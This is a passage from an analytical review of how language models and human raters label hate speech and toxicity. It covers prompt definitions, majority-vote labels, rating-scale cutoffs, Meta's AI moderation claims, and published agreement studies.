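| Meta's policy | +0.01 | −0.01 | −10 | +4 |
| Reddit's rule | +0.05 | +0.02 | −15 | −6 |
| Framework, with exclusions | +0.04 | 0.00 | −11 | 0 |
| Framework, without exclusions | +0.03 | 0.00 | −9 | −1 |

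Bunovska concludes that laws and platform policies generally guide models better than framework-built definitions. For Qwen, this is true of every law and policy except Meta's policy, which made its verdicts worse. Of the verdicts that changed under that policy, 62% went from right to wrong, and she suggests that the policy's length may be the cause. But for Flan-T5, both framework definitions raised F1 more than Croatian law or Meta's policy did. Reddit's rule and Bulgarian law did best with both models, but with two examples of each type and no significance tests, that may reflect those two texts more than laws and policies in general.

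The definitions had little effect on what the models labeled hate speech, changing between 5% and 10% of the verdicts. Even with Bulgarian law in the prompt, Flan-T5 flagged as hate speech 54% of the sentences that were not hate speech under that law, and Qwen flagged 77%.

A definition can also change which mistakes a model makes while leaving the total almost the same. Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, gave Llama 3 seven definitions, and its accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%. With a restrictive definition, it wrongly flagged 424 texts and missed 179 hateful ones. With a definition based on Croatian law, it wrongly flagged 544 and missed 53. The totals are nearly equal (603 and 597), but a forum using the Croatian definition would silence more innocent users and let through less hate. With the same definition, a larger Qwen model erred in the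 opposite direction, wrongly flagging 249 texts and missing 469. A moderator therefore can't assume that a definition tested on one model will work the same way on another.

Dragomir kept HateCheck's original labels for all seven definitions, but Croatian law concerns public incitement to violence or hatred, so some of Qwen's 469 misses may be correct readings of a narrower rule. However, Llama was wrong on 355 texts under every definition, and 195 of those were denunciations that quoted or referred to hate. No sensible reading of the definitions would count these as hateful. The newer models that Wang and Song tested judge such denunciations much better, so Llama's weakness here probably has more to do with its age than with the method.

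Bateni (2026), in *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, found that examples worked better than definitions. Across three small models, the average macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts) was 83.8 without a definition, 83.6 with HateCheck's definition and 83.0 with a structured version of it. Adding the eight labeled examples most similar to each text raised the average from 80.7 to 90.0. But the gain would probably be smaller on real posts, because those examples came from the test. The prompt for "I hate women" would include "I despise women" with its correct label.

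Definitions may also make a model's answers less consistent. Santos (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, simulated repeated runs of Llama 3 by sampling from the probabilities it gave to each answer. Two runs agreed on 95.8% of texts without a definition, 95.2% with Reddit's rule and 93.4% with Bulgarian law. The model's probabilities also matched HateCheck's labels less well with either definition, but those labels follow HateCheck's own definition, so a model that correctly applied Bulgarian law would score worse too.

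*Which definition of hate speech* (Xiong, 2026) examines what models do without a definition. Llama 3.1 and the newer Gemma 4 answered the yes-or-no question accurately and were good at identifying the targeted group. They failed on the framework's criterion of dominance, which concerns the social standing of the group under attack, and labeled almost all hostile speech as dominating. A model can thus reach the right verdict without making a distinction that some rules depend on, such as Reddit's, which protects marginalized groups but not dominant ones.

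### What counts as a mistake at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is handing much of its moderation to language models. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Axios, reports that AI was doing about half of the company's content review by June. When Meta (2026) announced the newer systems in March, it said people would still make the most complex decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts.

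In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's moderation systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

Both sides could be right, because an average can improve while results get worse in one language or for one kind of post. They may also mean different things by "mistake." For Meta, a mistake is a decision that its own staff judge to break its written rules, the Community Standards. Before a system goes live, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is prescriptive labeling, with those reviewers supplying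 the gold label. Meta's test should count the removal of satire that the rules allow as a mistake, but it will count the removal of a post that the rules forbid as correct, even if employees or users find the post harmless.

The 13% is also a relative figure. If people got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the AI systems would get 87 wrong, but Meta didn't give either error rate in its statement or specify which decisions it counted. Meta gave more precise figures earlier in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which put its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Those figures cover wrongful removals by people and software together, but not violations that both missed.

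The standard itself can also change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows that the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. The company also plans to use AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples, mistakes they share may go unnoticed, as Perspective's could when researchers used it for both filtering and grading.

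Training could hide errors in the same way. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, says the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If experienced reviewers habitually misread a kind of joke, a model that copies them will do well in Meta's test. Some employees say the company's performance measures are inadequate, which Meta denies. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini but recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta didn't say in its statement which model produced the 13% figure, and a result for one wouldn't necessarily hold for the other.

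To support its claim, Meta would need to publish how it chose the test posts, how often its expert reviewers agreed with each other, and the rates of wrongful removals and missed violations for each language and policy. The experts should also have judged the posts without seeing the AI's decision. The employees' accounts are good evidence that mistakes happen, but they can't show how often, or whether human moderators would have made fewer. To measure that, independent raters fluent in the relevant languages would need to check a random sample of decisions against the rules, including decisions to leave posts up. Appeals are a poor substitute because many people never appeal, and appeals against removals don't reveal abuse that the system missed.

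On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, opened an inquiry into how companies should use language models for moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks the public how these systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, and how to test and audit them. The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, but that access is confidential, so outsiders may not be able to check everything behind its conclusions. The Board will judge moderation against international human rights norms, a different standard from the one in Meta's own tests, so it can find that a removal was wrong even when the model applied Meta's rule correctly.

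## What is lost when judgements become yes or no

Whether raters give an opinion or apply a rule, researchers usually turn their answers into a single yes or no before comparing them with a model's. They may take the majority answer, drop the answers that say "unclear", split a graded scale at a threshold, or merge one category into another. Each step discards different information, and researchers who report only "binary labels" may have used all four.

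### The raters who lost the vote

HateWiC is a dataset of example sentences from Wiktionary, each containing a term that may or may not be hateful in that sentence. Three raters judged each one. *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification* (Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2025) gives the votes for 3,845 sentences. By majority vote, the term is hateful in 1,815 sentences, but all three raters agreed on only 971 of those. In another 761, the term counts as not hateful although one rater called it hateful. The majority label therefore omits a dissenting vote on 42% of the sentences.

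Sometimes the final label is one that most raters did not choose. For *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), five raters labeled about 8,300 Amharic tweets and all agreed on 39% of them. When two labels tied with two votes each, the researchers gave priority to "hate", then to "offensive". A tweet with two votes for hate, two for normal and one for offensive therefore entered the dataset as hateful.

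The outvoted raters may also be the people a comment is about. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that the targeted group can be a small fraction of the rater pool. Suppose it makes up 10% of the pool, and every member finds a comment offensive, as do 30% of the other raters. Then 37% of the pool objects, but a majority vote among five random raters would label the comment not offensive 73% of the time, and that gold label would not show that everyone in the targeted group objected.

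Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes "jury learning", a system in which moderators explicitly choose the mix of people whose votes a classifier should predict. The moderators who tried it picked juries that were more diverse than the full pool of raters, which changed 14% of toxicity decisions.

### How often a new panel would disagree

Even when nobody's view is systematically outvoted, chance decides many majority labels. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic, and a researcher picks five of them at random. The comment gets the toxic label if three, four or five of them call it toxic:

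10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which raters say "toxic". The panel therefore calls the comment toxic 68% of the time. When it does, a second panel of five would reverse the label 32% of the time. If we also include the cases where the first panel says "not toxic", two independent panels would give different labels 43% of the time.

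| People who would call the comment toxic | Panel of three says toxic | Panel of five says toxic | Two panels of five differ | Best possible match with one random person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 43% | 60% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 27% | 70% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 11% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 2% | 90% |

When 90% of people would call a comment toxic, a new panel reverses a toxic label less than 1% of the time. Majority labels are very reliable for some texts but close to a coin toss for others, and a dataset that keeps only the labels doesn't show which labels are reliable.

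Larger panels help, but slowly. A comment that 60% of people find toxic would need about 65 raters to get the toxic label 95% of the time. Even then, no labeler can match a randomly chosen person on this comment more than 60% of the time, because "toxic" agrees with 60% of people and "not toxic" with 40%. A labeler that reproduced the exact split by answering "toxic" 60% of the time would do worse, at 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

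This arithmetic also helps to interpret a weak result for language models. Loftus and colleagues asked versions of Llama 3 whether each HateWiC term was hateful, and the best reached a macro F1 of 0.76 against the majority label. When they asked how many of the raters would call the term hateful, with answers from "none" to "all", no version scored above 0.31. The models were small, and choosing among several answers is harder than choosing between two, but three raters are also a very noisy sample. If 60% of people find a term hateful, the most likely count is two of three raters, which occurs only 43% of the time. Even a model given the true share would therefore get the count wrong at least 57% of the time.

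### Scoring a classifier against every rater

Before today's language models existed, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed how much disagreement between raters matters. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, they first estimated how much of the disagreement in the Civil Comments labels came from carelessness or a passing change of mind. They then compared a toxicity classifier's answers with those of individual raters instead of the majority.

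Gordon and colleagues could separate slips from settled opinions because the data include 100,696 cases in which a rater judged the same comment again. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time. If a rater slips, or departs from their usual answer, with probability f, two of their answers will differ with probability 2f(1 − f), so 29% means f is about 18%. For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, Gordon and colleagues estimated that 54% of the votes reflected a settled opinion that the comment was toxic, 28% reflected a settled opinion that it was not, and 18% were slips.

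They then tested a classifier with a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. They measured its ROC AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.973 against the majority labels but only 0.726 against the raters' settled opinions. Precision hardly changed (0.53 to 0.51), but recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50. Many people had objected to comments that the majority accepted, and each of those objections now counted as a miss.

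A better classifier would not have helped much. Gordon and colleagues ran the same test on an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's answer, and its ROC AUC fell from 1 to 0.734. The real classifier's score was already close to that. On two tasks with less room for opinion, the imaginary classifier was still 91% accurate at naming the object in a photograph and 99.7% accurate at choosing the right meaning of a word.

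The exact size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain because the researchers had to estimate which votes were slips. They checked the method on 2,662 cases in which a rater had judged the same comment at least three times, and it closed only about 27% of the gap between the accuracy based on single votes and the accuracy based on raters' most common answers. But any labeler that gives one answer per comment, including a current language model, faces the same limit.

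### The raters who couldn't say

Civil Comments raters could also answer "hard to say". Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, describe a comment's score as the share of raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic", so "hard to say" has the same effect as "not toxic". Suppose four of ten raters call a comment toxic, four can't say and two call it acceptable. Its score is 0.4, which is below the usual cutoff of 0.5, so it counts as not toxic. Without the unsure answers, its score would be four out of six, or about 0.67, and it would count as toxic.

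Deleting unclear answers can be harmless. For the Amharic dataset, researchers excluded the 42 tweets labelled "indeterminate", which were unintelligible or in another language, so the test lost almost nothing. HateXplain left out the 919 posts that split its raters three ways, and Piot and colleagues dropped comments with an "unclear" vote. These exclusions are more of a problem, because the texts may be readable but hard to judge. Gordon and colleagues object that removing contested texts can raise a classifier's test score, but people will go on posting such texts after the classifier is in use.

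A rater may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable answers, but a yes-or-no question makes them pick one. In a case study with Civil Comments, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that such forced choices make toxic content seem rarer than it is. They also affected which language model looked like the best judge. The ranking of the models reversed when the researchers assumed that forcing the choice had a strong enough effect. Because the size of that effect was assumed, the reversal shows only that forced choices could mislead someone who is picking a model.

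A prompt can also let a model answer "hard to say". *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gave two Claude models all four Civil Comments answers, including that one.

### Where to cut the scale

The Civil Comments score also merges "toxic" with "very toxic", so it measures the share of raters who found a comment toxic rather than how toxic they found it. A comment that all ten raters found somewhat rude scores 1, the same as one that all ten found extremely hateful.

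Any cutoff also exaggerates small differences near it and hides large ones elsewhere. Jo and colleagues give the example of a scale from 0 to 1 divided into three equal categories. A text that moves from 0.30 to 0.36 changes from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic", while one that moves from 0.70 to 0.95 stays "strongly toxic".

Models have cutoffs too, although a yes-or-no prompt leaves it to the model to choose one. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, measured the effect on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They collected comments that raters had not labeled toxic, offensive or hateful, depending on the dataset. They asked GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic, yes or no, and separately asked it for a rating from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). These are the resulting false-positive rates:

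| Dataset | Acceptable comments | Yes-or-no prompt | Rating of 4 or 5 | Rating of 3 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Comments | 30,000 | 7.5% | 1.7% | 18.0% |
| SBIC (offensiveness) | 29,919 | 13.4% | 5.8% | 24.7% |
| IsHate (hate speech) | 17,869 | 23.5% | 15.8% | 36.5% |

On Civil Comments, GPT-4o seems four times as prone to over-flagging with the yes-or-no prompt as with a cutoff of 4, but less than half as prone as with a cutoff of 3. Its threshold for answering "yes" is somewhere between the two. A false-positive rate from a yes-or-no prompt therefore depends partly on a threshold that the person who wrote the prompt did not choose or see.

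Raters had judged all of these comments acceptable, so the test couldn't measure how many toxic comments each method would miss. A stricter cutoff nearly always misses more, so these results don't show that a rating prompt with a cutoff of 4 is best. Another probable reason for the high rates for IsHate is that its raters had looked for hate speech, while the prompt asked about toxicity, which is much broader.

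### Why GPT-4o flagged acceptable comments

Wang and colleagues found that models' reactions to swear words, slurs and insults, the usual explanation for over-flagging, account for only part of it. With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o flagged 49% of the acceptable Civil Comments that contained such words and 5.6% of those that didn't. But comments without offensive words were so much more common that they made up 70% of the false positives.

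Wang and colleagues think models also associate certain topics with toxicity. To test this, they gave three other models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B) short comments and asked who had probably written each one, and in what situation. They measured how much closer the scene the model described was to various topics than the comment itself was. Scenes about politics were more typical of comments the models had wrongly flagged than of comments they had correctly passed. For GPT-4 Turbo, the same was true of debates and conspiracy theories.

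The researchers acknowledge that an imagined scene isn't necessarily the reason for a verdict, so they also ran an experiment. They put different openings before the same 5,000 acceptable comments and asked the models to rate them. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1.0% of the comments after a neutral opening, 1.4% when the opening attributed them to a Democrat in a discussion about politics, and 2.1% when it attributed them to a Republican. In the same order, the figures were 5.6%, 5.7% and 6.6% for Llama, and 0.6%, 0.6% and 0.8% for GPT-4.

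The experiment is good evidence that a topic can change a verdict, because only the opening differed. But the largest change was only 1.2 percentage points, which is weak evidence that topics cause most false positives. The researchers didn't run the experiment on GPT-4o, so the explanation for that model's errors is an extrapolation.

Some of the false positives may instead come from the majority vote. GPT-4 Turbo flagged the comment "Silence would suit you better", which was labelled acceptable, though many readers would call it rude. If some of the comment's raters also found it rude but were outvoted, the model's agreement with them was counted as an error.

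### Asking newer models for a rating

When a prompt asks for a rating, whoever uses the model can choose the cutoff. Recent models are quite good at this kind of rating. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 15 people rate each of several hundred sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7. They then asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, to rate 521 of the sentences with various prompts and scales. A model's ratings were too high or too low overall by an average of 0.16 points. Errors on individual sentences were larger, averaging more than half a point in 83% of the combinations of model, prompt and scale.

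Real comments would probably be harder to rank. Another language model wrote the test sentences to cover a range of toxicity, and texts are easier to rank when their toxicity varies more. In the same test, Perspective's scores were 0.82 points too low, but the comparison is a little unfair because Perspective estimates how likely people are to call a text toxic, not how toxic the text is.

The choice of scale can also change the result. Jo and colleagues had five recent models score texts for toxicity, sentiment and political leaning on 16 scales, which differed in range and in whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved about 20% of the texts into a different third of the scale. Toxicity scores were the most sensitive, particularly to negative numbers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that models rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average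 when the scale ran from −3 to 3. They suspect that models treat the zero in the middle as "neutral", which would suit a scale from sad to happy but not a toxicity scale, where a neutral sentence belongs at the bottom.

The two studies differ on whether a more detailed prompt helps. Jo and colleagues gave the models a rubric that divided toxicity into several aspects, but the scores remained just as sensitive to the scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that longer prompts reduced the problem with negative numbers and brought toxicity ratings closer to people's. Their longer prompts included example sentences with ratings, which may make the meaning of a number clearer than a list of criteria does.

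The best scale is also unsettled. Vaugrante and Hagendorff got slightly smaller errors with scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than with coarser ones, while *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models and people agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5. In that study, twelve graduate students used every scale themselves, which makes the comparison fairer, but only 25 of the 150 items came from a toxicity dataset. For now, researchers who want ratings should use one scale throughout and choose the cutoff by checking it against human labels.

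### When offensive texts disappear

The last reduction merges categories. Grouping HateXplain's offensive posts with hate speech, instead of counting them as not hateful, nearly doubles the share of posts labeled yes. Some researchers avoid this choice by leaving such texts out, as Barakat and Jaf did with texts labeled "abusive".

Kim's (2025) master's thesis at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, shows that a test without offensive texts can overstate how well a model detects hate speech. Kim trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on tweets that Davidson and colleagues had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither ("clean"). In one experiment, Kim removed all the tweets labeled offensive from both training and testing, then tested the same model again with them included. The table shows how well each version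 detected hate speech, averaged over five training runs.

| Training tweets | Test tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful and clean | Hateful and clean | 93% | 87% | 0.90 |
| Hateful and clean | All | 8% | 87% | 0.14 |
| All, with offensive counted as not hateful | All | 42% | 46% | 0.44 |
| All, as three classes | All | 46% | 43% | 0.44 |

The model with an F1 of 0.90 had learned to tell abusive tweets from clean ones. When the offensive tweets were added back to the test, it labelled 81% of them hateful. Kim suggests that the first test may also have been easier because hateful tweets made up a larger share of it, but this explains only a small part of the fall in F1. If the model had labelled only 2.4% of offensive tweets hateful, as it did with clean ones, F1 on the full test would have been about 0.77.

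The drop to 0.14 is partly because the model's training data contained no offensive tweets. The versions trained with offensive tweets are a fairer comparison, but their F1 was still only 0.44. The problem would also be milder on an ordinary feed, where offensive posts are much rarer than in Davidson's collection.

Keeping three classes showed what kind of errors the model made, although it didn't make the model better at finding hate speech than merging offensive with clean tweets did. Of 147 hateful tweets, the model labeled about 63 correctly, called 72 offensive and called 12 clean. A moderator may not mind hateful tweets being labeled offensive if both categories break the rules, but would mind them being labeled clean. Keeping the classes separate also let Kim merge them later. When Kim combined the three-class model's "hateful" and "offensive" answers, its macro F1 for separating abusive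 from clean tweets was 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 of a model trained only for that task.

### When yes or no is good enough

There are still good reasons to use binary labels. A moderator has to either leave a comment up or take it down. Gordon and colleagues criticize majority labels, but they make the same point against models that only predict how raters will split. Even if such a model predicted every split perfectly, someone would still have to decide what to do with the comment. Testing a labeler on its yes-or-no decisions measures the output a website will use.

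Binary labels also take less work to collect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff needed 9,000 ratings to measure the toxicity of 600 sentences. With three yes-or-no votes each, the same number of judgments would label 3,000 sentences, and a larger test is more likely to reveal rare kinds of error.

The claim that raters use binary labels more consistently is harder to assess. If one rater says "toxic" and another says "very toxic", they disagree on a four-answer question but agree on a yes-or-no one. Merging answers can only remove disagreements, so raw agreement never falls. But merging them also raises the agreement expected by chance, so kappa may not improve. Jo and colleagues review survey research with mixed findings on whether scales with more points are more or less reliable.

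*Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) argues that dividing content into hate speech and everything else is unlikely to be reliable, because ordinary raters can't always tell hate speech from offensive language and hate speech laws set different thresholds. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that this is too pessimistic, since their raters also had to answer yes or no and agreed closely once they had detailed guidelines. A clear rule seems to matter more than the number of possible answers.

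Binary labels therefore work well when a detailed rule settles most cases, or when nearly everyone would give the same answer without one. They also need to match the decision the system makes. A label for "hateful" is a poor test of a system that removes all insults, and a test of hate detection has to include offensive texts if the system will receive them. Binary labels are poorly suited to measuring how people feel about contested jokes or deciding which of two hateful posts is worse.

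Even a website that has to make yes-or-no decisions benefits from keeping the individual votes, because a simple majority isn't always the right cutoff. Suppose its moderators think that upsetting one person by removing a comment is twice as bad as upsetting one person by leaving it up. They should then remove a comment only if more than two-thirds of people would call it toxic, so a comment that 60% find toxic should stay up. If they only wanted to put a warning in front of it, they might accept a much lower cutoff, such as a third. They can't apply either cutoff to a dataset that records only the majority label, even though its creators paid for every vote.

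## How closely models match majority labels

Researchers began comparing ChatGPT with paid raters within weeks of its release in November 2022. Most tests, then and since, have used the raters' majority label as the correct answer. The published results range from agreement no better than chance to agreement better than a typical rater's.

### ChatGPT in 2023

In *"HOT" ChatGPT*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) used 3,481 comments on political news from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Five raters had judged whether each comment was hateful, offensive or toxic. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the same questions with the same one-sentence definitions, and reported accuracy of about 80%.

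The table shows the results when the model was told to answer only yes or no. The paper doesn't report kappa or the accuracy of a labeler that never flags anything, but both can be calculated from its other figures.

| Question | Base rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful | 12% | 87% | 88% | 45% | 34% | 0.32 |
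| Offensive | 25% | 82% | 75% | 67% | 55% | 0.49 |
| Toxic | 23% | 75% | 77% | 47% | 86% | 0.44 |

On two of the three questions, flagging nothing would have been slightly more accurate than using ChatGPT. The kappas show that ChatGPT agreed with the raters more than chance would explain, but an accuracy of 80% makes the agreement look closer than it was.

ChatGPT also used "toxic" more broadly than the raters did. It flagged about 1,470 comments as toxic, compared with the raters' 801. When the researchers asked for an explanation with each answer, ChatGPT labeled 97% of the comments it found offensive as toxic too, while the raters labeled 72% of the comments they found offensive as toxic. One comment that ChatGPT called toxic said only that a news story was "completely false", with the hashtag #fakenews. ChatGPT explained that the dismissive tone would discourage discussion. That is a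 fair reading of the definition, which mentions comments that make people want to leave, but most raters seem to have required more before calling a comment toxic. When Li and colleagues asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, F1 for toxic comments kept rising as they raised the cutoff to 0.9, the highest they tried.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. When ChatGPT got the question in the raters' exact wording, it caught 74% of the hateful comments, with a precision of 30%. Telling it to answer only yes or no lowered recall to 34% and raised precision to 45%. Randomness explains little of this difference, because ChatGPT gave nearly the same answers when the researchers repeated a prompt (alpha of 0.90 to 0.98).

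Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, tested ChatGPT on implicit hate, which expresses hostility without openly hateful words. They gave it 795 tweets from the Latent Hatred dataset, and it classified 636 of them as hateful. They describe this as 80% agreement, but every tweet was labelled hateful in the dataset, so the figure measures only recall, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

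They then asked new raters about the tweets on which ChatGPT had disagreed with the gold label. On a scale from −1 (not hateful) to 1 (hateful), the average answer was −0.41, so the new raters mostly agreed with ChatGPT. This is some evidence that the gold labels were doubtful, but the researchers didn't ask new raters about the 636 tweets on which ChatGPT and the gold label agreed. New raters might have reversed some of those labels too, which would have counted against ChatGPT.

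The new raters were also easy to influence. Their average rose to 0.29 when they saw the dataset's own explanation of why a tweet was hateful, and fell to −0.52 when they saw ChatGPT's explanation of its answer. So if people check a model's labels while reading its reasons, their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right.

### Flagging the topic instead of the hate

In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) included harmless texts, which Huang's test lacked. They drew on three datasets of implicit hate, removed texts with profanity, and kept equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open models, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, with five kinds of prompt.

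The two open models over-flagged on Latent Hatred and on SBIC, a collection of posts labeled for social bias. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to harmless texts that mention sensitive groups and topics, such as a news headline about vandals who targeted the home of Black women. Over-flagging was much less common on the third dataset, ToxiGen, whose harmless texts rarely combine a sensitive group with a sensitive topic. GPT-3.5 was more balanced and tended to miss hate instead.

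The most extreme result came from a prompt that offered Mixtral two options, "A: Yes" and "B: No". On SBIC, Mixtral flagged every text and had an F1 of 0.67, the score that flagging everything gives when half the texts are hateful. On ToxiGen, with the same prompt, it caught only 16% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged none. On Latent Hatred, its F1 was between 0.67 and 0.70 with all five prompts, hardly better than flagging everything would score.

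Over-flagging would be easier to manage if a model's confidence showed which verdicts to check. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways, by asking the model for a percentage, counting how often it gave the same answer to varied prompts, and reading the probability it assigned to its answer. Each method gave scores in much the same narrow range whether the dataset was easy or hard. On Latent Hatred, the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one was 50% to 67%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The answer probabilities did much better on ToxiGen, at 89% to 96%, but the models made few mistakes there, so warnings were less needed.

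### Three small models and three raters

Piot and colleagues compared models with individual raters as well as with the majority. They used HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech and DETESTS, which contains 9,906 posts in Spanish. They tested Mistral Nemo, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

| Comparison | DETESTS | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
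| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two raters, on average | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| One rater and the other two | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Nemo and the majority | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Llama and the majority | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek and the majority | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Nemo agreed modestly with people, and the other two models agreed with them at close to chance level. Piot and colleagues compared Nemo with two raters at a time, as they had done for each person, and got kappas of about 0.30, 0.24 and 0.22, roughly half of a person's score or less.

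Combining the models by majority vote lowered agreement with people. Llama and the DeepSeek model derived from it agreed with each other (kappa of 0.41 to 0.60) far more than either did with people, so they outvoted Nemo. The three models' majority vote had a kappa of only 0.02 to 0.07 with the majority of the raters.

The results for Llama and DeepSeek may be due to the setup as much as the models. In Xiong's thesis, Llama 3.1 accurately answered a yes-or-no question about hate speech. Piot and colleagues ran compressed versions of the models and blocked every output except "True" and "False", so a model trained to reason in writing could not do so. Their results are a good reason not to use these models this way, but they are weak evidence about what language models can do.

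The paper's breakdown of errors on HateXplain is harder to interpret. Most of Llama's and DeepSeek's errors were missed hate, while most of Nemo's were false flags. The paper reports that Llama missed 2,794 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 691, but if those counts covered all of the roughly 5,930 hateful posts in the dataset, Llama's kappa would be about 0.54, not 0.03. The counts may come from only part of the data.

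The paper also reports the share of hate that the models' majority vote missed for each targeted group, including 36% for Jewish people, 30% for African people, 20% for Muslims and 11% for women. Piot and colleagues conclude that models recognize sexist hate well and hate against other minorities less well. But the group totals behind these percentages add up to almost 30,000, or five for every hateful post in the dataset, while the missed posts were tagged with about two groups each. The totals therefore almost certainly include posts that weren't hateful. The low figure for women could just mean that raters called few of the posts about women hateful, so it doesn't contradict Wang and Song's finding that some newer models miss hatred of women more often than hatred of other groups.

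Piot and colleagues suspected that kappa underrated the models' agreement with people because it treats every disagreement as an error, so they also used cross-replication reliability. This measure divides the average agreement between people and models by the square root of the product of the agreement within each group. Two groups whose members often disagree among themselves can still get a high score if their overall tendencies are similar. The score was 0.36 for DETESTS and 0.41 for each of the other two datasets.

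Much of that improvement comes from the division. The average kappa between a person and a model was only about 0.1, but it was divided by a small number because the models also agreed poorly with each other. This adjustment makes sense for raters whose disagreements reflect different but reasonable opinions. It is harder to justify when two of the three models are close to chance.

### Can a poor labeler rank classifiers?

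In a second experiment, Piot and colleagues tested whether a model's labels can still identify the best of several classifiers when the model labels posts badly. They started with an imaginary classifier that always gives the raters' majority label, then made worse ones by flipping a random share of its answers. They calculated each classifier's F1 against the raters' labels and again against the model's, then compared the two resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation.

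Nemo's labels gave a tau of at least 0.95 on every dataset. Llama's gave 0.79 to 0.93, although Llama had barely agreed with the raters. Piot and colleagues conclude that models can replace human raters when comparing classifiers, as long as someone first checks the rankings on the dataset being used.

But random flipping makes this test very easy. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts are hateful. A weak labeler that flags 30 of them and 35 of the other 700 misses 90% of the hateful posts, and its kappa with the raters is 0.06. A useless labeler that flags 5% of the posts in each group has a kappa of 0. The table shows how classifiers with different shares of flipped answers would score.

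| Answers flipped | Posts the classifier flags | F1 against raters | F1 against weak labeler | F1 against useless labeler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 300 | 1.00 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 20% | 380 | 0.71 | 0.139 | 0.088 |
| 40% | 460 | 0.47 | 0.122 | 0.090 |

The weak labeler ranks the classifiers correctly, even though its F1 scores are far too low. Random flips affect all kinds of posts equally, so each flip weakens any link between the labeler and the raters. A slight positive link is usually enough to recover the order. The useless labeler reverses the order because noisier classifiers flag more posts, so they overlap with its flags slightly more often.

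This explains the one failure that Piot and colleagues found. DeepSeek's labels gave a tau of −0.75 on Measuring Hate Speech, the only dataset on which a model's kappa with the majority was negative. Tau was 0.42 on HateXplain, where DeepSeek's kappa was 0.005, and 0.89 on DETESTS, even though kappa was only 0.04.

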